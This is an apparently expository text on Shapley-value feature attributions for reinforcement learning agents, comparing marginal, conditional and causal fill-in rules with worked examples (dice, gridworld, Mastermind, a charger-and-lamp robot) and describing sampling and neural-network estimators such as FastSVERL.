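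Tic-Tac-Toe produces the opposite pattern to Gridworld-A. The agent plays X against a minimax opponent, which plays perfectly, and receives -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An optimal agent draws every game, so every state it visits has a value of 0. Information about the board therefore never changes the prediction, and all nine squares get a prediction attribution of zero.

In another position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must take the bottom-centre square or lose. An agent that could not see the board would choose among the free squares according to how often it plays them in general, and would lose whenever it missed the block. The nine outcome attributions therefore add up to the probability that this agent would miss the block. The opponent's two marks get the largest shares because they determine where the agent must move. The critic alone would give the impression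 that nothing on the board mattered.

In Mastermind the two attributions can even have opposite signs for the same feature. Beechey and colleagues follow one episode of the two-letter game in which the hidden code is AB and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB. The features are the letters and clues on the board. The game is small enough to work out what the features have to share at each turn:

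| Turn | Value of the state | Observer's forecast without information | Total prediction attribution | Return if the agent acts without information | Total outcome attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | -1 | -0.625 | -0.375 | -1 | 0 |
| Second | -0.5 | -0.625 | +0.125 | -1.125 | +0.625 |
| Third | 0 | -0.625 | +0.625 | -0.875 | +0.875 |

On the first turn, all four guesses are equally good. Seeing that the board is empty can't improve the agent's choice, so every feature gets an outcome attribution of zero. An observer who sees the empty board expects a lower return, because all of the agent's mistakes are still to come, so the empty bottom row gets large negative prediction attributions.

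On the second turn, the board shows the guess AA and a clue that one letter is in the right place. Half of all the agent's turns are first turns, so an agent without information would waste a guess by repeating AA half the time. An agent that knows only the clue chooses between AB and BA, the two codes still possible. This raises its expected return from -1.125 to -0.5, which is as good as seeing the whole board, so it makes sense that the clue gets a large positive outcome attribution. The clue's prediction attribution is still strongly negative, because for an observer who already knows the rest of the board, learning the clue raises the expected further loss from 1/3 of a point to 1/2.

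By the third turn, only one code is still possible. The agent uses the previous guess and its clues to find that code, and an observer can use them to predict that the agent will lose no more points. The guess and clues therefore get high attributions in both games.

### Using the averaged policy by itself

The averaged policy can also be used to attribute the agent's behaviour. Instead of measuring a return, the analyst sets $v(C) = \pi_C(a \mid s)$ for one action $a$ and divides the change in that action's probability among the features. Like prediction attributions, these attributions average to zero over the agent's visits to states.

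A feature's contribution to the probability of the best action can differ from its contribution to the return, because the return also depends on what the agent does the rest of the time and how bad those actions are. Gridworld-C, another grid in the 2023 paper, has two examples. In one state, x raises the probability of the best action, north, more than y does, but the two have equal outcome attributions because x also makes the worst action, east, more likely. In another state, x and y raise the probability of north equally, but y has the larger outcome attribution because knowing x alone makes the agent more likely to choose the worst action there, west.

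*ReShap* applies behaviour attribution to Atari games played from images and to a simulated control task. A neural network condenses each image into 16 numbers, which serve as the state features. The method records what the agent does over 1,000 episodes, attributes its decisions to the 16 features, and fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the agent. The attributions help people interpret the simpler model but are not used to choose its training data.

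An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), grouped states by their Shapley values, searched for states on the borders between groups, and trained the simpler model on those. The newer approach depends less on the attributions, since a mistake in them can no longer spoil the imitation.

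One agent in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, and its attributions were negligible even though the ghosts and pellets still determined its score. As in Gridworld-A, the averaged policy should give this result because hiding features from an agent that always takes the same action doesn't change what it does.

The paper also gives a formula for policies that output a single action. This formula averages the actions themselves, which Beechey and colleagues had warned is meaningless when actions are separate options. For example, if 1 stands for left, 2 for fire and 3 for right, and an agent goes left half the time and right half the time, its average action is 2, which means fire. Averaging the probability of each action avoids this problem.

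Rachum and colleagues suggest keeping the procedure for hiding features but replacing the return with a measure of whatever behaviour worries a developer. For a self-driving car, this could be tailgating, measured as the average probability that the car does not slow down when close behind another vehicle. The attributions would then divide the tendency to tailgate among inputs such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and its relative speed. Such a measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of situations, so computing it would not require running the car to estimate returns. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented the idea, and note that the original method had been tried only on small problems with exact solutions.

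## Choosing what happens to the features left out

The prediction game and the outcome game both fill in unknown features with values from visited states that match the known features. An analyst could instead use a fixed placeholder, draw from all visited states, or account for which features cause which. These choices can give different attributions for the same critic in the same state.

Suppose a robot's critic uses two yes/no features, whether a charger is in reach and whether a lamp is lit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

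$$\hat V = 8 \times \text{charger} + 2 \times \text{lamp}$$

The lamp is lit exactly when the charger is in reach, which happens in half of the robot's visits. The robot therefore sees only two states, one worth 10 and one worth 0. The state to explain is the one worth 10.

### Five rules for one critic

- A zero baseline sets every unknown feature to 0.
- Marginal fill-in draws the unknown features from all visits, whatever the known features are.
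- Conditional fill-in draws them only from visits that match the known features.
- Cause-first ordering uses conditional fill-in but counts only the orders in which a cause becomes known before its effect. Suppose that having the charger in reach causes the lamp to light, perhaps through a sensor.
- Causal intervention sets the known features by hand and lets the consequences follow. Moving the charger into reach lights the lamp, but lighting the lamp by hand doesn't bring the charger any closer.

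The middle columns give the value of each coalition.

| Rule | Nothing known | Charger only | Lamp only | Both | Charger's share | Lamp's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Marginal fill-in | 5 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Conditional fill-in | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional, charger first | 5 | 10 | not used | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Causal intervention | 5 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

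Under marginal fill-in, an analyst who knows only that the charger is in reach still treats the lamp as lit half the time, so the coalition is worth $8 + 2 \times 0.5 = 9$. The lamp alone gives $8 \times 0.5 + 2 = 6$. Averaging over the two orders,

$$\phi_{\text{charger}} = \tfrac12[(9-5)+(10-6)] = 4, \qquad \phi_{\text{lamp}} = \tfrac12[(6-5)+(10-9)] = 1$$

Under conditional fill-in, either feature reveals the whole state. Whichever becomes known first raises the forecast from 5 to 10, and the other then adds nothing. The shares add up to 10 under the zero baseline and to 5 under the other rules, because those rules start from the average visited state.

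Papers use different names for these rules. Marginal fill-in is also called "off-manifold" or "interventional", and conditional fill-in is also called "on-manifold" or "observational". But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a rule that follows the causal structure of the data, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the label.

### Two critics that agree in every visited state

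A second critic, $10 \times \text{charger}$, also gives 10 and 0 in the two visited states. Marginal fill-in now gives the charger 5 and the lamp 0, because it reflects the critic's formula, in which the lamp does not appear. Conditional fill-in still gives each feature 2.5, because it reflects the information in the features, and the lamp predicts the critic's output as well as before.

If the lamp's bulb burns out while the charger is in reach, the first critic's estimate drops to 8 and the second's stays at 10. An engineer who wants to anticipate this needs to know about each critic's formula. Conditional attributions can't help because they are identical for the two critics, but they are what someone needs to find out what an observer could learn from the lamp. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the general point that neither choice is right for every purpose and that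 the choice should depend on the application.

The formula itself may depend partly on the critic's starting weights, though. Suppose the critic is linear and learns by temporal-difference updates. Each update changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value, and the two features always have the same value, so their weights always change by the same amount. If the weights start at 6 and 0, they end at 8 and 2. If both start at 0, both end at 5. The robot's experience determines only that the weights sum to 10, so the marginal shares of 4 and 1 partly reflect the starting weights. Weights of 30 and -20 would also fit all the visited states, and marginal fill-in would then give the charger 15 and the lamp -10.

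### The reference distribution

Marginal and conditional fill-in both need a reference distribution over states to supply the missing values. Its effect is easiest to see with independent features, where the two rules agree. If the charger is in reach in half of the reference states, independently of the lamp, its share under the first critic is $8 \times (1 - 0.5) = 4$. If it is in reach in 90% of them, its share falls to $8 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.8$, even though the critic and the state being explained are the same.

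Sundararajan and Najmi give a similar example, a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. When both are 2, the one that is more often 2 gets less credit, even though the model treats them identically. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the result because the attributions explain why an output differs from the average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to that difference. Their defense seems right, as long as nobody reads the 0.8 as the importance of chargers in general.

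For a reinforcement learning agent, the reference states are usually those its policy visits. As the robot gets better at staying near a charger, the charger's attribution shrinks, even if the critic's weight for it stays at 8. Someone comparing attributions from two stages of training should either use the same reference states for both or expect part of the change to come from the policy.

Different ways of counting visits also give different references. The prediction game counts every visit equally, but many training algorithms discount later visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start, so discounting favours features that matter early in an episode.

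An analyst can draw the missing features together, from a single visit, or separately, and the choice changes the attributions. Suppose the critic were $10 \times \text{charger} \times \text{lamp}$. Drawing both features from the same visit gives an average of 5. Drawing them separately gives 2.5, because a charger in reach and a lit lamp then coincide in only a quarter of the draws. Each feature's share rises from 2.5 to 3.75, and the shares no longer add up to the difference from the robot's actual average of 5. Janzing and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the missing features together.

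### Why some researchers leave out the correlations

The SHAP package is one source of the dispute. According to Janzing and colleagues, its creators defined coalition values by conditional fill-in but approximated them with marginal fill-in, which is easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues objected to this work because they thought coalition values should be defined by marginal fill-in instead.

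They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into a program. Changing one input leaves the others as they were, however strongly the real features depend on each other. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore an average over the usual distribution of the rest, which is marginal fill-in. Their example is the second critic divided by ten, which equals the first of two identical yes/no features. When both features are 1, conditional fill-in gives the second feature an attribution of 1/4, although the function never uses it.

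This is consistent with Shapley's nullity axiom, which concerns the coalition values. Under conditional fill-in, knowing only the lamp feature raises the coalition value from 5 to 10, so the lamp isn't a null player, even when the critic ignores it.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten features. The model does not use seven of them, but conditional fill-in gave all seven nonzero attributions. They also give an example in which raising a feature raises the output but lowers the feature's attribution. The states $(x,y) = (1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally common, and the output is $100x + y$. In $(1,0)$ the attribution of $y$ is about +16.1, because $y = 0$ implies $x = 1$. In $(1,1)$ it is about -7.9. Someone could easily conclude from these numbers that the model penalises $y$.

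Sparse data causes a more practical problem. If every feature value in a state is unique in the data, as a robot's joint angles are when recorded to several decimals, any one feature identifies that single visit. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same share, whatever the critic computes. An analyst can count nearby values as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions depend on how close the values must be to match.

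Sundararajan and Najmi propose using a baseline, one complete state that supplies all the missing values. They prove that only this method satisfies a list of conditions on the model itself, including zero credit for unused features and no drop in a feature's credit when raising the feature raises the output. The analyst still has to choose the baseline. The charger and lamp get 8 and 2 when the baseline is the empty state, but both get zero when it is the charger-and-lamp state itself. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. To explain a rejected loan, for example, the analyst can choose a baseline that keeps the applicant's age and changes only things the applicant could change.

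### Why others keep them

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, object that marginal fill-in evaluates models on combinations of feature values that never occur. For the robot, this means evaluating the critic on a state with the charger in reach and the lamp dark. Because no such state appeared in training, nothing makes the critic's output there sensible, and a neural network could output almost any value.

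They tested this with synthetic data in which 99% of points had 20 features that were consistent with each other, up to noise. In the other 1%, the first five features were inconsistent with the remaining fifteen. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Marginal fill-in failed to rank them highest for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional fill-in failed far less often. The marginal calculation had created new outliers by mixing features from different points. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the detector does react to those mixtures, so the attributions describe the detector correctly. But the attributions are then a poor explanation of what makes the original point unusual.

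Frye and colleagues also conclude that marginal attributions can hide a bias that remains in a model. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, because features such as marital status and relationship carry much of the same information as sex. Marginal fill-in gave sex zero credit in the second version, while conditional fill-in gave similar results for both.

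Sundararajan and Najmi use a fairness example to support the opposite conclusion. If a model follows a lender's rule against using some feature, conditional fill-in may still give that feature credit and lead an auditor to believe the lender broke the rule. The two examples don't conflict if one auditor wants to know whether the formula uses the feature and the other wants to know whether the predictions track it.

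Conditional attributions also agree with Shapley values computed by retraining the model without some of its features. Frye and colleagues used a model that predicted from ten yes/no answers whether people had taken LSD. They trained a new model on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracies. These values agreed with the original model's conditional attributions, averaged over the data.

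Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal ones can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial.

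### Changing an attribution without changing the predictions

A developer can manipulate marginal fill-in to produce a particular attribution by changing the critic's output in states the agent never visits, as the critic with weights of 30 and -20 shows. No test on visited states will reveal the change. Conditional fill-in prevents this because it never uses the unvisited states.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that conditional fill-in is still vulnerable to changes in the critic's estimates for rarely visited states. Suppose the known features match only two states, each accounting for one in a thousand visits. Each state then has half the weight in the conditional average. Raising the critic's estimate by 100 in one of them raises the coalition value by 50, even though the average estimate over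 all visits rises by only 0.1. With many features, most coalitions match very few visits, so such cases aren't unusual.

Frye and colleagues tested their concealment argument on census data with a deliberate bias involving sex. They changed the network's behaviour on inputs unlike the data while keeping more than 99% of its test predictions the same. The attribution for sex became negative under both a fixed baseline and marginal fill-in, and fell by more than half under two versions of conditional fill-in. The argument therefore favours conditional fill-in, although that method can also understate a bias.

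Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the model's output by the probability of the filled-in state. With the empty state as baseline, the two impossible combinations get a value of zero whatever the critic predicts for them, and the state with both charger and lamp gets $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. Both critics then give 2.5 to each feature. In the census test, the attribution for sex fell only slightly. The drawback is that this method splits the product of value and probability among the features. If the robot reached the charger in only 1% of visits, the method would split 0.1 instead of 5, although the critic's estimate would still be 10. This is awkward for an analyst who wants to explain that estimate.

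### Adding causes

Conditional fill-in gives the charger and the lamp equal credit whichever causes the other. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, think an explanation should depend on this, and define the coalition value as the average output after someone actively sets the known features:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}[\hat V(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)]$$

The operator $do$ marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation. For the first critic, the result depends on why the charger and the lamp go together:

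| Why they go together | Charger only | Lamp only | Charger's share | Lamp's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charger lights the lamp | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The lamp summons the charger | 9 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| A timer controls both | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Each brings about the other | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All four worlds produce the same data, so an analyst can't determine from the data which row applies. With a timer, the causal shares equal the marginal ones, and with mutual influence they equal the conditional ones. The method of Heskes and colleagues can also split each share into a direct and an indirect part. In the first row, the charger gets 4 for its own term in the critic and 0.5 for its effect on the lamp.

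Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal fill-in attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and the causal version credited both season and temperature, in different amounts on the two days. Heskes and colleagues find this closer to how people explain things, though they say user studies still have to confirm it. Janzing and colleagues had already set this goal aside. They want to explain the program, and for that it is enough to know that its inputs cause its output.

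In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep conditional fill-in but drop Shapley's symmetry axiom, so that an analyst can put causes before effects. They see no reason to split credit equally between two features when one completely determines the other. In a census model, they placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later features.

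Heskes and colleagues reply that a causal link of zero strength can change an asymmetric attribution. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the values become 0 and 1/2, even though neither feature affects the other. Heskes and colleagues think the asymmetric version may suit cases with a clear order in time, but prefer the symmetric one when the causal assumptions might be wrong.

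Cause-first ordering can also hide which features a critic uses. A third critic, $10 \times \text{lamp}$, ignores the charger, but cause-first ordering gives the charger 5 and the lamp 0. Causal intervention gives each 2.5. However, causal intervention still has to evaluate the critic on a lit lamp with no charger, so it can be manipulated through unvisited states, much like marginal fill-in. With weights of 30 on the charger and -20 on the lamp, it gives the charger 10 and the lamp -5, while cause-first ordering still gives 5 and 0.

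### States a policy avoids

Most of this dispute concerns fixed datasets such as census records, where some combinations of features are impossible. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour creates some of the correlations. The lamp beside the charger might be lit only because the robot always switches it on when parking there. An unlit lamp is then still possible, and the robot would see one if it parked without switching the lamp on.

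This weakens the objection that marginal fill-in uses impossible states, but the critic has still not been trained on them. It also creates a problem for conditional fill-in, because if the robot stops using the lamp switch, the correlation disappears and the conditional attributions change, even if the critic stays the same. Beechey and colleagues note that their framework also works with marginal fill-in.

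### Training an agent to handle missing features

One way to avoid the choice is to train the agent on incomplete states. A placeholder for "unknown" won't work without such training because, as Beechey and colleagues point out, the agent has no reason to interpret it as missing information.

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Connect Four, in which players drop coloured pieces into a grid to line up four. On each training turn, they hid the colours of a random share of the pieces but still showed which cells were occupied, so the agent could make legal moves. A single network produced both the policy and a value estimate. One agent trained with every colour visible, a second with up to half of them hidden, and a third with up to all of them hidden.

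They tested the agents with all colours visible against a search program that simulated 500 or 2,000 games before each move:

| Colours hidden in training | Win rate, 500 simulations | Win rate, 2,000 simulations | Optimal moves found, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 91.0% | 39 |
| Up to half | 79.3% | 49.7% | 39 |
| Up to all | 68.4% | 32.8% | 29 |

Learning to play with missing colours made the agents weaker. Wäldchen and colleagues chose the second agent for their comparison of explanation methods. But a full Shapley calculation also needs boards with most or all colours hidden, and only the third agent saw such boards in training.

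Such an agent chooses its moves during training with colours hidden, so its value estimate for an incomplete board is a forecast for a player who also lacks information, whereas in the prediction game only the forecaster does. Attributions of these estimates would therefore mix how much a piece's colour informs the forecast with how much knowing it helps the player.

### Causal values for a robot arm

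*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares two rules on a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The paper explains the policy's actions, not its critic, but explaining a critic involves the same choice of rule. The state had eight features: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The reference states came from 15 test runs on the real robot, excluding the runs being explained.

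For the causal version, Remman and colleagues ordered the features with the target angle first, then the joints, then the gripper and distances, and finally the lever's angle. In both versions, the gripper mattered least for moving the joints while the arm was pushing the lever. The causal version attributed more to the joint angles than marginal fill-in did, and less to the distances. They prefer the causal result because the actions control the joints directly, and it is hard to control a joint without knowing its position.

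This is weak evidence for the causal version. The researchers chose the causal order, and they say that the joints got more credit because they came earlier in it. Their software also required them to treat the joints as influencing the gripper, which they doubted, and to give the target angle a place in the order, though they believed it affected no other feature. That belief about the target angle is true of the mechanics but probably not of the recorded data, because the policy uses the target angle to decide how to move, which influences where the joints are a moment later. Any causal diagram of states from a running agent has to allow for the policy as a cause.

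### Both fill-ins on a critic

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) applies both marginal and conditional fill-in to a critic during training. Its method, RSA2C, has two variants, KME and CME. According to the equations, KME uses marginal fill-in (off-manifold) and CME uses conditional fill-in (on-manifold), but the abstract reverses the two manifold labels.

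The critic estimates a state's value from its similarity to a set of stored states $s^{(j)}$, each with a weight $\eta_j$. The similarity of two states is the product of their similarities $k_i$ on each feature. For marginal fill-in, the method can therefore keep the factors for the known features and average the rest over $n$ sampled states $s^{(m)}$:

$$v_s(C) = \sum_j \eta_j \prod_{i \in C} k_i\bigl(s_i, s_i^{(j)}\bigr) \cdot \frac1n \sum_{m=1}^n \prod_{i \notin C} k_i\bigl(s_i^{(m)}, s_i^{(j)}\bigr)$$

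Conditional fill-in replaces the plain average with one that depends on the known features, which takes more computation.

RSA2C then uses the attributions as weights when its policy computes the similarity between two states, so differences in high-scoring features count for more. The weights have to be positive, so the method raises any below a small floor. It is unclear from the definition whether the method takes absolute values first. If it doesn't, a feature that strongly lowers the value would count as little as one that has no effect.

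The paper reports tests of RSA2C on balancing a pendulum and on making a two-legged robot walk. The table shows mean returns over ten training runs, with standard deviations. SAC is a widely used method based on neural networks.

| Method | Pendulum | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, marginal | -139.8 ± 26.0 | 279.2 ± 6.7 |
| RSA2C, conditional | -141.9 ± 26.8 | 275.7 ± 13.4 |
| Same weight for every feature | -693.1 ± 334.8 | 264.9 ± 30.0 |
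| No attribution weights | -719.0 ± 69.2 | 263.9 ± 16.6 |
| SAC | -160.5 ± 41.2 | 313.5 ± 2.4 |

Attribution weights helped a great deal on the pendulum and a little on the walker. On a third task, a four-legged robot with 105 state features, every version built on similarities levelled off at a return of about 950 to 980, while SAC reached about 3,764. The two fill-ins earned almost equal returns throughout, so neither is preferable on that basis. Conditional fill-in took about 3% longer per round of training on the pendulum and 25% longer on the four-legged robot.

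The attributions did differ. The pendulum's state consists of the cosine and sine of its angle and its speed of rotation. The squares of the cosine and sine always sum to 1, so marginal fill-in evaluates the critic at positions that can't exist, such as a cosine of 1 with a sine of 0.9. Early in training, marginal fill-in ranked the cosine first, then the speed, then the sine, and a single feature often dominated. Conditional fill-in emphasised the sine at first and later spread the credit more evenly, with the sine and cosine leading. Similarly, in the charger and lamp example, conditional fill-in divided credit equally between features that carried the same information.

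The paper treats both patterns as physically sensible. It explains the early marginal ranking by the need to build momentum, and the early conditional emphasis on the sine by the need to find the right direction to swing. Since both rankings have plausible explanations, plausibility doesn't help much in choosing between them.

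## Computing the attributions

Adding a feature doubles the number of coalitions. The dice game has 4 coalitions, few enough to work through by hand, but 16 features give 65,536 and 36 features give about 69 billion. In the prediction game, every coalition value is an average over states, so Beechey and Şimşek give the computational complexity of one exact attribution as $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$ for $n$ features and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. The outcome game also needs a separate return estimate for each pair of state and coalition.

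### How far exact calculation goes

Beechey and colleagues treat a small version of Minesweeper as roughly the limit for direct calculation. The player opens squares on a 4-by-4 grid while trying to avoid two hidden mines. With the 16 squares as features and about 175,000 states, calculating the attributions for one state directly takes about 11.5 billion steps. They show attributions for two states, and even for these they estimated the outcome returns by playing games to the end. For a version of Mastermind with 15 features and over 100,000 states, Beechey and Şimşek could compute exact prediction attributions but not exact outcome attributions.

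For predictions, an analyst can compare each visited state with the state being explained just once, record which features match, and build the averages for all coalitions from those records. In Minesweeper, this takes a few million steps instead of 11.5 billion, although the work still doubles with each added feature.

For outcomes, the altered policy differs from the original only in the explained state $s$. It is therefore enough to know two numbers per action: $r_a$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ until the agent returns to $s$ or the episode ends, and $d_a$, the expected discount at the moment of return (zero if it never returns). Then, for every coalition,

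$$v_s(C) = \frac{\sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s)\, r_a}{1 - \sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s)\, d_a}$$

In state 1 of the five-state gridworld, going east has $r = 6$ and $d = 0$, while going north into the wall has $r = -1$ and $d = 1$. If the agent goes east with probability $q$, the formula gives $7 - 1/q$, as before. In Mastermind and Minesweeper, the board changes with every move, so the agent can't return to a state, and $v_s(C)$ is a weighted average of action values. A simulator then has to try every action in $s$, but it doesn't need separate runs for each coalition.

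An analyst can also reduce the number of features, as *ReShap* does by condensing 28,224 pixel values into 16 numbers. This makes the Shapley sum manageable, but the analyst then has to work out what each number represents.

### Estimating by sampling

Sampling avoids going through all the coalitions. Beechey and colleagues adapt a standard method to the prediction game. To estimate the attribution of feature $i$ in state $s$:

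1. Put the features in a random order, and let $C$ be the features that come before $i$.
2. From the agent's logged visits, pick a random state $s'$ that matches $s$ on $C$ and on $i$.
3. Pick a random state $s''$ that matches $s$ on $C$, whatever its value of $i$.
4. Record the difference $\hat V(s') - \hat V(s'')$.
5. Repeat from step 1 and average the differences.

For the 3 in the dice state (3,6), the recorded differences have a standard deviation of about 0.24 around the true attribution of -0.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 550 repetitions, and halving it takes four times as many.

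The outcome version needs the environment as well as the log:

1. Choose $C$ as before.
2. Put the agent in $s$. Pick a random logged state that matches $s$ on $C$ and $i$, and take the action the agent would take in that look-alike state.
3. Let the agent continue with its ordinary policy. Whenever it comes back to $s$, pick a new look-alike and act on that.
4. Record the discounted return.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with look-alikes that only have to match on $C$, and subtract this return from the first.
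6. Repeat from step 1 and average the differences.

Drawing a new look-alike on each visit keeps the agent from getting stuck. In state 1 of the gridworld, an agent that knows only its y-coordinate draws state 2 as its look-alike two times out of three, and walks north into the wall. It would never leave if it kept that look-alike, but with a new draw each time it leaves in three attempts on average.

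Beechey and colleagues only outline these procedures and don't test their speed or accuracy. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) provides some evidence on closed-loop tasks. It uses sampled Shapley values to explain robot policies, but divides credit among blocks that combine a phase of the task with a type of input, not among state features. In a test game small enough to evaluate every coalition, sampling 128 random orders gave a mean absolute error below 0.03, and the rank correlation with the true ordering was above 0.89 in all three scenarios.

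Some estimators are more efficient than sampling random orders. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) compared estimators on eight problems with 14 to 101 features, allowing about 100 coalition evaluations per feature. On a health survey with 79 features, sampling random orders had a mean squared error of 0.0035, compared with 0.00062 for LeverageSHAP, which fits a regression to the sampled coalitions, and 0.000058 for the paper's own method.

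Many of the better estimators evaluate each coalition together with its complement, meaning all the features it leaves out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this helps. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)) + (v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}))\bigr]$$

Both brackets compare a coalition with its complement. The same is true for any number of features, so anything that raises a coalition and its complement equally does not affect the attributions, and evaluating the two together cancels it. These tests used ordinary models rather than reinforcement learning agents, but the result holds for any characteristic function, including both games here.

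All the sampling procedures for agents still depend on finding matching states in the log. With many features, the only match for a large coalition may be $s$ itself. Beechey and colleagues suggest training a model on the agent's experience to generate plausible matches.

### Training networks to output attributions

Sampling must be repeated for every state and whenever the policy changes. To avoid this, Beechey and Şimşek trained neural networks to learn the attributions for all states together. They presented this method, FastSVERL, at NeurIPS in 2025.

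*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to explain ordinary predictive models. On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, a common sampling method needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match what the network achieved in a single pass.

For predictions, FastSVERL uses two networks. The first learns the characteristic function. It receives a state in which a placeholder hides the features outside a random coalition $C$, and it tries to predict the critic's estimate for the full state:

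$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[\hat V(s) - \hat v_\beta(s_C)\bigr]^2$$

Here $s$ is a state the agent visited and $\beta$ are the network's weights. The placeholder works because this network, unlike the agent, is trained on inputs that contain it. Beechey and Şimşek found that placeholders far outside the normal range of feature values made training unstable, so they used values close to that range.

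This loss can't reach zero. If the network's input includes only that the first die shows 3, the critic's estimate could be 0.36, 0.50 or 0.67, but the network must output a single number. The best output is the average, 0.45, as with the observer's forecast, and this is the coalition value. Even a perfect network has a mean squared error of about 0.015, so the loss doesn't directly show how accurate the network is.

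The second network takes the full state and outputs one attribution per feature. It learns to make the attributions in each coalition add up to what that coalition is worth:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C \sim w}\Bigl[v_s(C) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s;\theta)\Bigr]^2$$

The coalitions come from a particular distribution,

$$w(C) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

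which favours very small and very large coalitions. With four features, for instance, a coalition of one or three is twice as likely as a given coalition of two. With these weights, the best fit is the Shapley value, provided that the attributions add up to the right total. A final correction ensures this by spreading any difference equally:

$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac1n\Bigl(\hat V(s) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

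In the example of the robot with the charger and the lamp, under conditional fill-in, each feature alone raises the forecast from 5 to 10, so the best uncorrected fit gives each feature 5. The attributions should total 5, not 10, so the correction subtracts 2.5 from each, which leaves each feature with its Shapley value of 2.5. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never moves the estimates further from the true values. When the network is imperfect, though, the correction can give a small attribution to a feature whose Shapley value is zero.

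Outcome attributions use the same second network, but their characteristic function is harder to learn. FastSVERL first trains a masked network to imitate the averaged policy $\pi_C$. It then trains one value function, $V(s \mid s_e, C)$, whose inputs include the state to explain, $s_e$, and the coalition. A single network thereby covers all the pairs that would otherwise need separate estimates. It learns from temporal-difference errors:

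$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma V'(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C)\bigr]^2$$

where $V'$ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target stable. To collect data, the procedure draws $s_e$ and $C$ at random at each step. If the agent happens to be in $s_e$, it acts on the features in $C$, and otherwise it acts normally. In an environment with billions of states the two would almost never coincide, so the data would contain hardly any of the altered actions.

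The alternative is to learn action values $Q(s, a \mid s_e, C)$ from stored experience, with a similar loss, and then average them using the altered policy:

$$v_s(C) \approx \sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s)\,Q(s, a \mid s, C)$$

Beechey and Şimşek prove that the prediction networks reach the exact values if they are flexible enough and training finds the best possible fit. They have no such proof for the outcome value function, because deep networks trained on their own estimates have no known general guarantee of convergence.

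### Accuracy in small environments

The main test used Mastermind-222, a version of the game with two-letter codes, two possible letters and two guesses. It has 8 features and 53 states, few enough to compute every attribution exactly. Each network was trained 20 times. The networks for the averaged policy, the outcome values and the outcome attributions all reached a mean squared error below 0.01.

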